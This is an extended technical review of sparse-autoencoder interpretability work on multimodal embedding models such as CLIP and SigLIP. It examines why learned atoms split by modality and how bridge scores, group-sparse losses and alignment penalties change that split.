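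Yan and colleagues applied this measure to the entries of CLIP's embeddings and to a TopK SAE trained on about 2.9 million pairs of web images and captions. The SAE had only as many atoms as the embeddings have entries, and 32 could fire for each input. CLIP's own entries leaned towards images. Of the four methods compared, the SAE had the most balanced scores. Yan and colleagues conclude that features with a single clear meaning tend to be more specific to one modality.

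Their result doesn't show how strong the split is. A feature counts as image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean, text-dominant if it is more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise. With these relative cutoffs, some features would count as image-dominant even if all scores lay between 0.49 and 0.51. Yan and colleagues also don't explain how they handle pairs in which a feature is inactive for both the image and the text, which makes the fraction 0/0. Many pairs are like this because an SAE sets most weights to zero.

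The counts they report for CLIP's 1,024 entries are also hard to reconcile with this rule. They list 426 image-dominant, 554 text-dominant and only 44 cross-modal features, but describe cross-modal features as the majority. Under this rule, those counts would put 96 percent of the values more than one standard deviation from the mean, which is possible only if nearly all of them sit just beyond that limit, in two very tight groups. The counts probably come from a different rule or contain a mistake.

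An experiment by Yan and colleagues gives some support for classing entries as image-dominant or text-dominant. Setting the 426 image-dominant entries to zero lowered accuracy in classifying images from 77.6 to 75.0 percent, compared with 75.7 percent after deleting 426 random entries. Deleting the text-dominant entries lowered accuracy for texts from 71.3 to 68.3 percent, compared with 69.3 percent for random ones. Both differences from random deletion are in the expected direction but are at most one percentage point, so these entries are only slightly more important to their own modality.

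According to *SAVERA* (2026), a paper on connecting trained vision and language models, Pach and colleagues changed the output of a multimodal language model by intervening on sparse features in a vision encoder (*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, 2025). This result does not tell us whether captions would activate the same features.

### Would subtracting the means change the result?

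Some of the split may come from the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Subtracting each modality's mean before training the SAE would remove this distance, much as SpLiCE does with its fixed dictionary of words. Neither Papadimitriou and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues report this test for a learned dictionary.

Many SAEs do subtract a vector before encoding. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard form as

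$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The SAE learns the vector $b_{\text{pre}}$, subtracts it from each embedding $x$ and adds it back after decoding. The SAE of Yan and colleagues includes such a vector, while the formula that Papadimitriou and colleagues give does not. But $b_{\text{pre}}$ is the same for images and texts, so it cannot remove the gap between them. If it lies midway between CLIP's image and text means, each mean is still 0.41 away from it, in opposite directions. An SAE's weights are never negative, so a single atom cannot represent both offsets, and the SAE needs at least one atom for images and another for texts.

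A small example shows that the distance between the means can also split the atoms for content. The first two coordinates stand for "surfboard" and "dog", and the third for modality:

| Input | Embedding | After subtracting its modality's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a surfboard | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.3, −0.3, 0) |
| Caption about a surfboard | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | (0.3, −0.3, 0) |
| Photograph of a dog | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (−0.3, 0.3, 0) |
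| Caption about a dog | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | (−0.3, 0.3, 0) |

The surfboard has exactly the same direction in the photograph and the caption. But if only one atom can fire for each embedding, the best dictionary for the original embeddings has four atoms, one for each row, and each fires for only one modality. After the subtraction, two atoms are enough, and both have a modality score of 0.5.

An SAE could represent each of the original embeddings with two active atoms, one for the concept ("surfboard" or "dog") and one for the modality ("image" or "text"). Images and text would then share the concept atoms. But a single atom that combines "surfboard" with "image" leaves room for another active atom, which is useful when each embedding has only about five. The dictionary can therefore be split by modality even if each concept has a direction that images and text share.

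Subtracting both means would probably have less effect in real embeddings. Dhimoïla and colleagues showed with a distance test that images and texts still differ after the subtraction, and an SAE could use these remaining differences to learn separate atoms for images and texts.

MP-SAE provides indirect evidence that removing modality first helps. If its dictionary contained an "image" atom at (0, 0, 1), it would choose this atom first for the surfboard photograph, because 0.8 is larger than 0.6. This would leave (0.6, 0, 0), the same remainder as for the caption after a "text" atom had removed its modality part. Costa and colleagues suggest that this is why MP-SAE's modality scores are less extreme. They also argue that an earlier method, which learned a translation from one modality to the other, amounts to a single step of MP-SAE. Subtracting the means might then have part of the same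 effect. This remains a hypothesis, because MP-SAE also chooses every later atom differently, and the experiment does not separate the effect of those choices from that of removing modality first.

A direct test would be to train the same BatchTopK SAE on the same embeddings with and without the subtraction, and check whether any new bimodal atoms fire for matching images and captions, not just for equal amounts of each. If nearly all the energy still belonged to single-modality atoms after the subtraction, the distance between the means could not be the main cause of the split.

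## How can a concept fire for one modality yet point away from modality?

An atom that fires only for images might encode nothing more than "this is an image". Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this on the one-sided atoms in their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found that many were poor guides to whether an embedding came from an image or a text. They attribute this to the SAE setting all low scores to zero, which can hide what an atom has in common with the other modality.

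### Using each atom as a classifier

The test uses only an atom's direction, not when the SAE activates it. It projects each embedding onto the atom and predicts the embedding's modality from the resulting score. Dhimoïla and colleagues use the same kind of test, with the average score as the cut-off. Suppose four photographs score 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and four captions score 0.3, 0, 0 and −0.1. The average is 0.15. Three photographs score above it and three captions score below it, so the test classifies six of the eight inputs correctly, an accuracy of 75 percent.

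In all four models, Papadimitriou and colleagues found atoms with a wide range of accuracies. CLIP and AIMv2 had the most atoms near 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Atoms with an accuracy near 100 percent tended to have high energy, meaning the SAE uses them a lot, but atoms with lower accuracy also held a significant share of the energy. These results come from histograms, which don't give exact shares.

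The paper describes the finding inconsistently. One version of its abstract describes many atoms as close to the modality subspace, here the span of the directions that separate images from texts, but the body describes them as almost orthogonal to it. Only the second description fits the results, because an atom close to the modality subspace should classify modality well. Papadimitriou and colleagues also write "nearly orthogonal" in their summary for the Kempner Institute, and the abstract of the conference version has the corrected wording.

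According to the body of the paper, many of the atoms are good modality classifiers, including some of the most heavily used, so the corrected abstract also goes too far in claiming that they are not. Only the remaining atoms need explaining, because they fire for one modality but barely distinguish it from the other.

### How a threshold can make an atom one-sided

Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a three-dimensional space. Images and texts lie in separate cones that point in different directions within a horizontal plane, and the vertical direction stands for "giraffe". Giraffe photographs and captions both extend upwards, so the vertical direction does not distinguish images from texts.

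Suppose an SAE learns an atom that leans slightly towards one modality. In the surfboard example from the previous section, the first coordinate stands for "surfboard" and the third for modality. The photograph is at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the caption at (0.6, 0, −0.8). An atom at (0.995, 0, −0.1) points almost exactly along "surfboard", with a slight lean towards texts. Its score, the dot product, is 0.68 with the caption and 0.52 with the photograph. If the SAE keeps only scores above 0.6, the atom fires for the caption but not for the photograph. It then looks like a text atom, although the photograph's score is also high compared with the −0.08 that a photograph of a dog, at (0, 0.6, 0.8), would get.

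In a real model, other content also affects the scores, so images and texts each have a range of scores on an atom. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and images score one standard deviation higher on average. If the threshold is three standard deviations above the text average, the atom fires for 2.3 percent of images and 0.13 percent of texts, or 17 times as often for images. Its modality score, the share of its energy that comes from images, is about 0.95. Yet the bell curves overlap so much that the best cut-off correctly classifies only 69 percent of inputs as image or text.

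The threshold has this effect because it selects only the extreme end of each curve, where a small shift changes the proportions a lot. The effect is stronger for atoms that fire rarely. With about five of 4,096 atoms active per embedding, the average atom in Papadimitriou and colleagues' SAEs fires for 0.12 percent of inputs. If only the 512 atoms with the most energy fired, the average would be about 1 percent. The table shows what the bell-curve model predicts at both rates, for equal numbers of images and texts:

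| Difference between average scores, in standard deviations | Accuracy as a classifier | Share of firings from images, atom fires for 1% of inputs | Share of firings from images, atom fires for 0.12% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 63% | 66% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 95% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 99% | 99.7% |

The explanation works well for atoms with an accuracy of about 70 percent or more, but badly for atoms close to 50 percent. Under it, an atom with an accuracy of 54 percent would fire about twice as often for one modality as for the other, which is far from firing for only one. If such an atom does fire for only one modality, the cause must be something other than a small shift between two similar bell curves.

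Papadimitriou and colleagues show the accuracies and modality scores in separate histograms, so it is also unclear how many atoms combine near-chance accuracy with one-sided use. Most atoms have an extreme modality score, but some have a score near 0.5, and the near-chance classifiers could be concentrated among those. Plotting each atom's accuracy against its modality score would show whether they are.

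Dhimoïla and colleagues made such a plot for their own SAEs. When they trained an SAE in the ordinary way, a significant number of the single-modality atoms classified in favour of the opposite modality. For example, an atom might fire only for images even though texts had higher scores on it. This is strong evidence that an atom can fire for one modality while its direction favours the other. However, a threshold on those same scores would not produce this mismatch if the scores for the two modalities followed similar bell curves.

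One possible reason is that the SAEs use matching pursuit. An atom chosen late is compared only with what remains of the embedding after the earlier atoms' contributions are subtracted, and the part that encodes modality may already have been removed.

### The atom does not decide when it fires

The SAEs of Papadimitriou and colleagues work differently, but the score that determines whether an atom fires also need not be the projection onto that atom. The encoder computes the score using its own weights for the atom, which can point in a different direction from the atom itself, as the formulas in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) show.

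The surfboard example shows how much this can matter. Let the atom be (1, 0, 0), which is exactly the "surfboard" direction and has no modality component at all. Let its encoder weights be (1, 0, 0.5), with an offset of −0.4:

| Input | Embedding | Projection onto the atom | Encoder score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a surfboard | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
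| Caption about a surfboard | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 0 |
| Photograph of a dog | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0 |
| Caption about a dog | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8 | 0 |

The encoder gives the photograph of the surfboard exactly the right weight and gives the caption none. The atom's modality score is therefore 1, but its accuracy as a modality classifier is 50 percent. The encoder itself has learned to distinguish the modalities, since the photograph and the caption have the same projection and no threshold on it could separate them.

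Unlike the bell-curve model, this would explain how near-chance atoms can fire for only one modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues illustrate their explanation with a plot of the dot products between embeddings and one atom, with the threshold marked. The plot reflects the SAE's behaviour only if the encoder weights point in nearly the same direction as the atom. Repeating the classifier test with the encoder weights would show whether they do. If the encoder weights classified modality much better than the atoms did, the encoder would be the main reason these atoms fire for only one modality.

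### What does near-chance accuracy show?

Near-chance accuracy means that images and texts overlap along an atom, but the atom can still be far from orthogonal to some directions that separate them. In the earlier example, where the third coordinate has a constant offset of 0.8 or −0.8, the direction (1, 0, 0) carries no information about modality. Yet it has a cosine of 0.6 with (0.6, 0, 0.8), which separates the modalities perfectly, since every image scores at least 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 and every text at most −0.28. Papadimitriou and colleagues interpret an accuracy of 50 percent as meaning that an atom is orthogonal to every linear direction that defines modality, which does not follow.

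The accuracy also depends on how much the embeddings vary along the atom. CLIP's mean image and text embeddings are 0.82 apart, so the average image and text scores differ by 0.082 on an atom with a cosine of 0.1 to the gap. The accuracy is then 87 percent if the scores within each modality have a standard deviation of 0.036, but 66 percent if the standard deviation is 0.1. SAEs learn atoms to reconstruct embeddings, so their atoms tend to lie along directions in which the embeddings vary a lot. This variation lowers an atom's accuracy without making the atom more orthogonal to the gap. Reporting the cosine between each atom and the gap would avoid the problem.

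An atom could also be nearly orthogonal to the gap by chance. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about ±0.044 with any fixed direction. Papadimitriou and colleagues don't compare their atoms with random directions, but we can estimate the result.

Let $g$ be the length of the gap, $d$ the number of dimensions and $s^2$ the average squared distance of an embedding from the mean of its own modality. A random direction has a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the gap, so the average image and text scores differ by about $g/\sqrt{d}$. The scores within one modality have a standard deviation of about $s/\sqrt{d}$. Measured in standard deviations, the typical difference is therefore

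$$\frac{g/\sqrt{d}}{s/\sqrt{d}}=\frac{g}{s}$$

and the number of dimensions cancels out. In CLIP, the average cosine within each modality is about 0.34 if the average between images and texts is near zero, so $s^2$ is about 0.66 and $s$ about 0.81. With a gap of 0.82, the typical difference is one standard deviation, the same as in the first bell-curve example.

If scores are bell-shaped, random directions would classify modality with an average accuracy of about 65 percent. About one in five would fall below 55 percent, and only one in a hundred would exceed 90 percent. We should therefore expect some near-chance atoms in CLIP even if their directions were meaningless. This group would be evidence that the atoms avoid modality only if it were clearly larger than the group among random directions with a similar spread of scores. The atoms near 100 percent are much more informative. Random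 directions almost never reach that accuracy, so these atoms do encode modality, at least in part.

The same estimate may help explain why models differ. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured a gap of 1.04 for SigLIP on COCO. This gives a typical difference of 1.5 standard deviations and an average accuracy of about 71 percent, with about one random direction in eight below 55 percent. SigLIP's larger gap would therefore give it fewer near-chance atoms than CLIP, whatever the atoms mean.

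### Near-chance accuracy and shared meaning

Papadimitriou and colleagues take near-chance accuracy as a sign that an atom may encode meaning shared by images and texts. One of their own SigLIP atoms shows how this inference could fail. It fires for captions that express uncertainty or opinion, with words such as "maybe", "probably" and "should". The researchers note that these captions share no clear visual content, so the atom seems to represent a feature of language.

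Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of images and captions, that 1 percent of the captions contain such words and score very high on the atom, and that the other captions have the same range of scores as the images. A cut-off just below the high scores classifies every image and that 1 percent of captions correctly, but gets the other captions wrong. The accuracy is only 50.5 percent, even though the atom's meaning occurs only in text. The same would be true of an image atom for a rare visual feature, such as the one in CLIP that fires for old film photographs with rounded edges. This happens because accuracy is calculated over all inputs, including the many that don't activate the atom and so have no bearing on its meaning.

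Matching pairs of captions and photographs would allow a better test of the threshold explanation, which is that the SAE discards a real response to the other modality. One could take the captions for which a text atom fires, find their photographs, and check how high these score on the atom compared with all other photographs. If a text atom for surfboards has a direction that photographs share, photographs of surfboards should rank near the top, even if none of them crosses the threshold. The matching photographs would probably rank no higher than others on the atom for "maybe" and "should".

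### The bridge score

Papadimitriou and colleagues do use matching pairs, but to connect atoms with each other. Their *bridge score* is high if an image atom and a text atom often fire together on matching pairs and also point in similar directions. Let $z_i$ be the weight of atom $i$ in an image's sparse code, $w_j$ the weight of atom $j$ in the code of the matching text, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ the two atoms, each of length one. The score is

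$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[z_i w_j]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all matching pairs. The first factor is large if the atoms fire strongly for the same pairs, and the second is the cosine between them.

Multiplying these two quantities may look arbitrary, but the formula follows from the dot product that the model uses to compare images with texts. The SAE rebuilds the image embedding as $\hat{x}=\sum_i z_i d_i$ and the text embedding as $\hat{y}=\sum_j w_j d_j$. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every combination of an image atom and a text atom. Averaged over the matching pairs, this becomes

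$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot\hat{y}]=\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}[z_i w_j]\,(d_i\cdot d_j)=\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}$$

The bridge scores of all pairs of atoms therefore add up to the average dot product between the reconstructions of matching images and texts, and each score is one pair's contribution. The sum includes pairs with $i=j$, where the same atom fires for both the image and the text and the cosine is 1. It leaves out any similarity between the original embeddings that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

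The table shows how to calculate the score for two pairs of atoms, using made-up numbers. One pair has an image atom and a text atom for surfboards. The other has two very common atoms that represent little more than "image" and "text". Every atom has a weight of 0.5 when it fires, so the product of two active weights is 0.25.

| | Surfboard atoms | Common atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Image atom fires for | 2% of images | 60% of images |
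| Text atom fires for | 2% of texts | 50% of texts |
| Both fire for | 1.5% of matching pairs | 30% of matching pairs |
| Average product of weights | 0.015 × 0.25 = 0.00375 | 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 |
| Cosine between the atoms | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Bridge score | 0.00225 | 0.0075 |

The common atoms have the higher bridge score even though they share no subject. They fire together on 30 percent of matching pairs, exactly the rate expected by chance (60 percent of 50 percent), and would do so just as often if every image were paired with the wrong caption.

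### Subtracting what happens by chance

The solution is to subtract the average product for mismatched pairs. If an image and a text come from unrelated pairs, their weights are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$B'_{ij}=\big(\mathbb{E}[z_i w_j]-\mathbb{E}[z_i]\,\mathbb{E}[w_j]\big)\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The common atoms have average weights of 0.30 and 0.25. Their product is 0.075, so the corrected score is zero. The surfboard atoms both have an average weight of 0.01. Their product is only 0.0001, so the score barely changes, from 0.00225 to 0.00219, and the surfboard atoms now rank first.

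The corrected scores also add up to a more useful total, the average dot product for matching pairs minus the average for mismatched pairs. CLIP's training depends on such differences. A pair of atoms that adds the same amount to every image-text combination raises the original total but does not help the model find the right caption.

Dhimoïla and colleagues call the first factor of the bridge score a "cross-covariance", but their formula, like the original, uses the plain average product, without the subtraction that a covariance normally includes. Lee and colleagues, who argue that one concept can have different directions in images and texts, instead use the correlation between the weights, which subtracts the chance level and divides by how much each atom's weight varies. In the example, the correlation is 0.74 for the surfboard atoms and 0 for the common ones. Unlike the corrected bridge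 score, it does not show how much a pair of atoms contributes to the dot product, because it gives rare and common atoms equal importance.

### Do bridges connect the same meaning?

Papadimitriou and colleagues also give a more abstract example than the banana atoms, from SigLIP. One image atom fires for pictures of many disorganised things. The text atoms with the highest bridge scores to it fire for captions about groups, such as a group of vases or a line of elephants walking together. Because the pictures and captions share no particular kind of object, Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that the model represents the idea of "several" across both modalities.

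This is a plausible interpretation, but the bridge score cannot confirm it. In a collection such as COCO, a photograph of a surfboard often also shows the sea, so an image atom for surfboards and a text atom for waves would fire together more often than by chance. If their directions were also somewhat similar, they would have a high bridge score despite having different meanings, and subtracting the chance level would not correct this. The score finds pairs of atoms that help match images with related texts, and these pairs don't always represent the same concept. The published examples also don't show how often the highest-scoring pairs make sense.

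The cosine in the formula creates a different problem, because two atoms might represent the same concept in orthogonal directions, and their bridge score would then be zero however often they fired together. It would therefore be circular to choose pairs with high bridge scores and then cite their high cosines as evidence that images and texts share directions. Testing that claim requires pairing the atoms without using their directions and then measuring the angles between them.

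Kaushik and colleagues score single atoms rather than pairs. They collect all images and texts that activate an atom and use a separate vision-language model to measure how similar each image is to each text. The score is the average similarity, weighted towards inputs that activate the atom strongly. An atom that fired for photographs of dogs and captions about cars would get a low score, even if its use were evenly divided between images and text. An atom that fires for only one modality always scores zero, so this measure would not detect the connection between the separate image and text atoms for bananas, which the bridge score found.

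### How much of the match comes from single-modality atoms?

Because the bridge scores add up to the average dot product, they can show how much of it comes from atoms that fire for only one modality. Dhimoïla and colleagues split the total into the scores of pairs with at least one bimodal atom, which fires for both modalities, and the scores of pairs with two unimodal atoms. They counted an atom as bimodal if its modality score, calculated with average squared weight as energy, was between 0.05 and 0.95.

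For CLIP and a BatchTopK SAE with eight atoms per dimension, the ratio between the two parts was 0.97, so pairs of unimodal atoms contributed about half of the total. This supports Papadimitriou and colleagues' claim that separate image and text atoms help connect the modalities. But the share varied between SAEs trained on the same model. It was about a third with TopK and three quarters with matching pursuit. The share for BatchTopK fell to about 27 percent with 64 atoms per dimension and more active atoms per input.

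Whether an atom counts as bimodal also depends on the cut-off. The atom in the first bell-curve example fires 17 times as often for images as for texts, but its modality score is just below 0.95, so it would count as bimodal. Dhimoïla and colleagues report that their results don't depend much on the cut-off, because most of their modality scores are close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

These totals also include the similarity that any image has with any text by chance. A few atoms that fire for nearly every image, and a few that fire for nearly every text, could account for much of the unimodal share without helping to match any particular image with its caption. The corrected scores would remove their contribution. Until someone repeats the calculation with those scores, it remains uncertain how much the single-modality atoms help to find the right caption.

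## Can one set of concepts serve both images and text?

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained their SAEs only to reconstruct embeddings, and most of the atoms fired for a single modality. This training doesn't favour one shared "surfboard" atom over separate atoms for photographs and captions if both options reconstruct the embeddings equally well. Two papers from 2026 argue that the split between image and text atoms comes at least partly from this objective. Both train SAEs on matching image-caption pairs, with a loss that is lower when the two embeddings in a pair use the same atoms.

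### A theorem about split dictionaries

Kaushik and colleagues call a dictionary *modality-split* if no image shares an active atom with any text. Their theorem concerns $n$ matching pairs whose dot products are all above some positive number. If a modality-split dictionary of $p$ atoms rebuilds every embedding exactly, with at most $K$ active atoms and no negative weights, then another dictionary, with $p+n$ atoms, rebuilds every embedding with at most $K+1$ active atoms. This second dictionary also gives the two sparse codes of each pair a positive dot product.

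The proof expands the dot product of an image and its caption into one term for each combination of an image atom and a text atom, as in the derivation of the bridge score. The dot product is positive and no weight is negative, so at least one image atom has a positive cosine with a text atom. The proof then splits that text atom into a part along the image atom and a remainder.

For example, suppose a photograph's embedding is the image atom (1, 0) with weight 1, and its caption's embedding is the text atom (0.6, 0.8) with weight 1. The two codes have no atom in common, so their dot product is 0. If we add the atom (0, 1) to the dictionary, the caption's embedding can be written as 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1). Its code now shares an atom with the photograph's, and their dot product is 0.6.

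Kaushik and colleagues conclude that poor alignment between the codes comes partly from how people train SAEs, not only from a failure of the linear representation hypothesis. The theorem shows that matching pairs never force a dictionary to be split. It is much weaker evidence that a useful shared dictionary exists, because it adds one atom for every training pair. A million pairs would need a million extra atoms, while the dictionaries that Kaushik and colleagues trained on CLIP have 8,192.

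The proof also holds regardless of what the atoms represent. If the image atom represented surfboards and the text atom represented the sea, a positive cosine would still be enough to give the pair a shared atom. The rewritten caption needs two active atoms instead of one, so an SAE with a tight limit on active atoms may still do better with a split dictionary.

### Making shared atoms cheaper

To encourage sharing in practice, Kaushik and colleagues add a *group-sparse* term to the loss. With $z_i$ and $w_i$ for the weights of atom $i$ in the codes of an image and its caption, the term is

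$$\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

If the image and the caption each use one atom with a weight of 0.5, this term is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 when the atoms are different and √0.5, or about 0.71, when they are the same. The full loss is the sum of the two reconstruction errors and a small multiple of this term (0.05 in the main CLIP experiment).

The second change is a random mask. Before the SAE selects the highest scores, it disables each atom with a probability of 0.2, using the same mask for the image and the caption. It must then encode both inputs with atoms from the same remaining set. Kaushik and colleagues also use the mask to reduce the number of *dead* atoms, which never fire. When the usual atoms are disabled, the SAE has to select others, so those can be trained too.

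A third difference, which the paper discusses less, is that the group-sparse SAE learns separate offsets for images and texts and subtracts the appropriate one before encoding. The standard SAE, as Kaushik and colleagues write it, has a single offset for both. Separate offsets could remove much of the distance between the average image and the average text, and that distance may cause part of the split. The paper doesn't include an SAE with separate offsets but no group-sparse term, which would show how much of the improvement comes from each.

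### Classifying images from their sparse codes

Kaushik and colleagues used zero-shot classification to test how well the codes match across modalities. They computed a sparse code for each image and each class description, and compared these codes instead of the embeddings. In a fully split dictionary, every image code would have a cosine of 0 with every class code, so classification would be no better than chance. The SAEs were trained on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and used 32 active atoms.

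| What the classifier compares | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes from a standard TopK SAE | 0.657 | 0.418 | 0.303 |
| Codes from a group-sparse SAE | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.354 |
| Codes from a group-sparse SAE with the mask | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.373 |
| Original CLIP embeddings | 0.916 | 0.687 | 0.686 |

The gains are good evidence that the shared atoms carry meaning, because the SAEs were never trained on these images paired with these class names. Most of the improvement came without the mask. The standard SAE was far from fully split into image-only and text-only atoms. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66 percent, where guessing would give 10 percent, so it must have had many atoms that linked images to the right words.

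On ImageNet, even the best codes are only about half as accurate as the embeddings. The split is probably not the main reason. Dhimoïla and colleagues classified ImageNet with embeddings rebuilt by their own SAE, a test that doesn't require any shared atoms, and accuracy for the smaller CLIP model still fell from 0.60 to 0.35. A sum of 20 atoms evidently loses many of the details that distinguish a thousand classes, and a sum of 32 probably does too.

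The benefit of the group-sparse term and mask grew with the number of active atoms. In a series of SAEs with eight atoms per dimension and a weaker group-sparse term, the gain on ImageNet was 0.03 with 16 active atoms, 0.05 with 32 and 0.11 with 64. This fits the theorem, in which sharing requires an extra active atom. It also suggests that Papadimitriou and colleagues may have made their dictionaries more split by allowing only five active atoms per embedding.

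Results for other models varied. With the weaker settings and 32 active atoms, the gain on ImageNet was 0.07 for CLIP, 0.08 for AIMv2 and 0.03 for SigLIP2. On CIFAR-10, the standard SAE for SigLIP2 reached 0.918, close to the 0.939 of the original embeddings, and the masked version scored slightly lower, at 0.906.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained SAEs on CLAP, a model that embeds audio and text in one space. Accuracy at recognising musical genres rose from 0.376 with standard codes to 0.705 with the group-sparse term, and was 0.672 when the mask was added. The original embeddings scored 0.710. On recognising instruments, the masked codes scored 0.354, higher than the original embeddings (0.339) and the standard codes (0.265). They measured how well music could be found from a description by *mean reciprocal rank*, which is 1 if the right piece always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes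 second. This rose from 0.023 to 0.061, compared with 0.075 for the original embeddings. The mismatch between codes therefore occurs with sound as well as pictures, and the same remedy works for both.

### Counting and naming shared atoms

The number of atoms that fired for both modalities also rose. For CLIP and COCO, it went from 5,364 to 6,909 out of 8,192. Kaushik and colleagues counted an atom as shared if it fired at least once for an image and once for a text among 10,000 pairs. An atom that fired for 500 photographs and one caption would count, although its modality score would be close to 1. So the results need not contradict Papadimitriou and colleagues, even though most atoms in the standard SAE were shared by this measure.

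To show how shared atoms can be useful, they trained a linear classifier to recognise blonde hair in CelebA portraits and looked for the atoms that contributed most to a positive answer. They named each atom after the word or phrase with the most similar embedding. With the standard SAE, the top seven names included "cactus", "heron" and "polar bear". With the masked group-sparse SAE, the top seven included "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "britney spears", although "golden retriever" appeared in both lists.

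The second list is more helpful, and it shows that the classifier associates blonde hair with women. However, the atoms in the first list may still be meaningful despite their strange names. An atom that fires only for images may include part of the image offset, which moves it away from all words and makes its nearest word an unreliable name. Naming atoms this way works only if they resemble text embeddings, so it favours the shared dictionary.

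### The Iso-Energy Assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues begin with a statistical assumption about shared concepts. If the same concept occurs in images and texts, they argue, its atom should have the same average energy in both. They define energy as the average squared weight, so for atom $k$ the *Iso-Energy Assumption* says

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_k^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_k^2]$$

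Many different dictionaries can fit the same embeddings, and we can't tell from the reconstruction error which one corresponds to the concepts that produced the data. We could narrow the choice by requiring the dictionary to meet a condition that shared concepts should satisfy.

Real captions may not meet this condition, because they leave out much of what a photograph shows. Suppose the sky is visible in 40 percent of photographs, but only 5 percent of captions mention it. If the atom for "sky" has the same weight whenever it fires, its energy is eight times higher for images, and its modality score is 0.89 instead of 0.5. The atom would still mean "sky" in both modalities. Dhimoïla and colleagues allow for some of this imbalance, since their cut-off still classifies an atom with a score of 0.89 as bimodal.

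### An SAE that aligns the codes

Their SAE uses matching pursuit, which chooses 20 atoms for each embedding, one at a time. Each step subtracts what earlier atoms have explained, so two similar atoms can't both account for the same part of an embedding, whereas they can in an ordinary TopK SAE.

The *aligned SAE* adds an alignment penalty to the usual loss. For a batch of $b$ matching pairs with codes $z_i$ and $w_i$, the total is

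$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\cos(z_i,w_i)$$

The second term lowers the loss when an image and its caption have similar codes, which is a stricter condition than equal average energy. Suppose an atom fires with the same weight for two photographs in a batch and for the captions of two other photographs. Its energy is the same in both modalities, so it satisfies the Iso-Energy Assumption, but it adds nothing to the cosine of any matching pair. Dhimoïla and colleagues say their assumption doesn't require matching individual inputs. That is true of its definition, but the training uses matched pairs of images and captions.

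The strength $\beta$ has to be small, typically about 0.0001. Below this, the penalty had almost no effect on CLIP, and above 0.001 the SAE learned atoms that fire for every input. These atoms make codes more similar even when the inputs share no meaning. For example, the codes (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding a third atom with a weight of 1 in both raises it to 0.8. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the largest $\beta$ that lowered $R^2$ by less than 0.05, and report that these constant atoms did not appear in practice.

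### A test with known atoms

Nobody knows the true atoms of CLIP, so Dhimoïla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial embeddings built from a known dictionary. In one dataset, each shared concept had almost the same direction in images and texts, with a cosine of 0.999. In the other, its image and text directions had a cosine only 0.1 above the average cosine of matching embeddings, so each concept needed separate atoms for images and texts.

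Each learned atom is paired with a true one, and the *matching accuracy* measures how similar their activation patterns are across inputs. It is 1 if every learned atom activates for the right inputs with the right relative weights.

| Artificial data | Standard SAE | Aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Shared directions (the assumption holds) | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Separate directions (the assumption fails) | 0.83 | 0.81 |

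The first row is the clearest evidence that ordinary training can produce a split. The standard SAE reconstructed the embeddings almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99, but it learned false unimodal atoms even though the embeddings contained shared ones. The penalty helped a lot, but 0.52 is far from full recovery. The second row suggests that the penalty doesn't create shared atoms where none exist.

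The second test doesn't fully settle the question, because the appendix constructs two dictionaries that produce exactly the same embeddings. One gives each concept an image atom and a text atom. The other gives it a common atom and adds separate atoms for what differs between modalities, much like the rewriting in Kaushik and colleagues' theorem. Dhimoïla and colleagues treat the first as correct when the image and text directions are far apart, and the second when they nearly coincide. For cosines in between, such as 0.6, the embeddings alone don't determine which dictionary is correct, and the experiment doesn't cover that case.

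### What changed in six models

They then trained standard and aligned SAEs on a million image-caption pairs from LAION, with eight atoms per dimension. Besides CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, they used OpenCLIP, a reimplementation of CLIP trained on LAION data. They compared the SAEs on four measures in addition to $R^2$.

The *probing score* checks whether unimodal atoms classify modality well and bimodal atoms do no better than chance. A unimodal atom's value is its accuracy, while a bimodal atom's value is 1 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.8 at 60 percent. The score is the average of these values, with more weight given to atoms with high energy.

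The *alignment ratio* is the total bridge score of pairs with at least one bimodal atom, divided by the total for pairs of unimodal atoms. A ratio of 4 means that unimodal pairs account for a fifth of the average dot product between matching images and texts.

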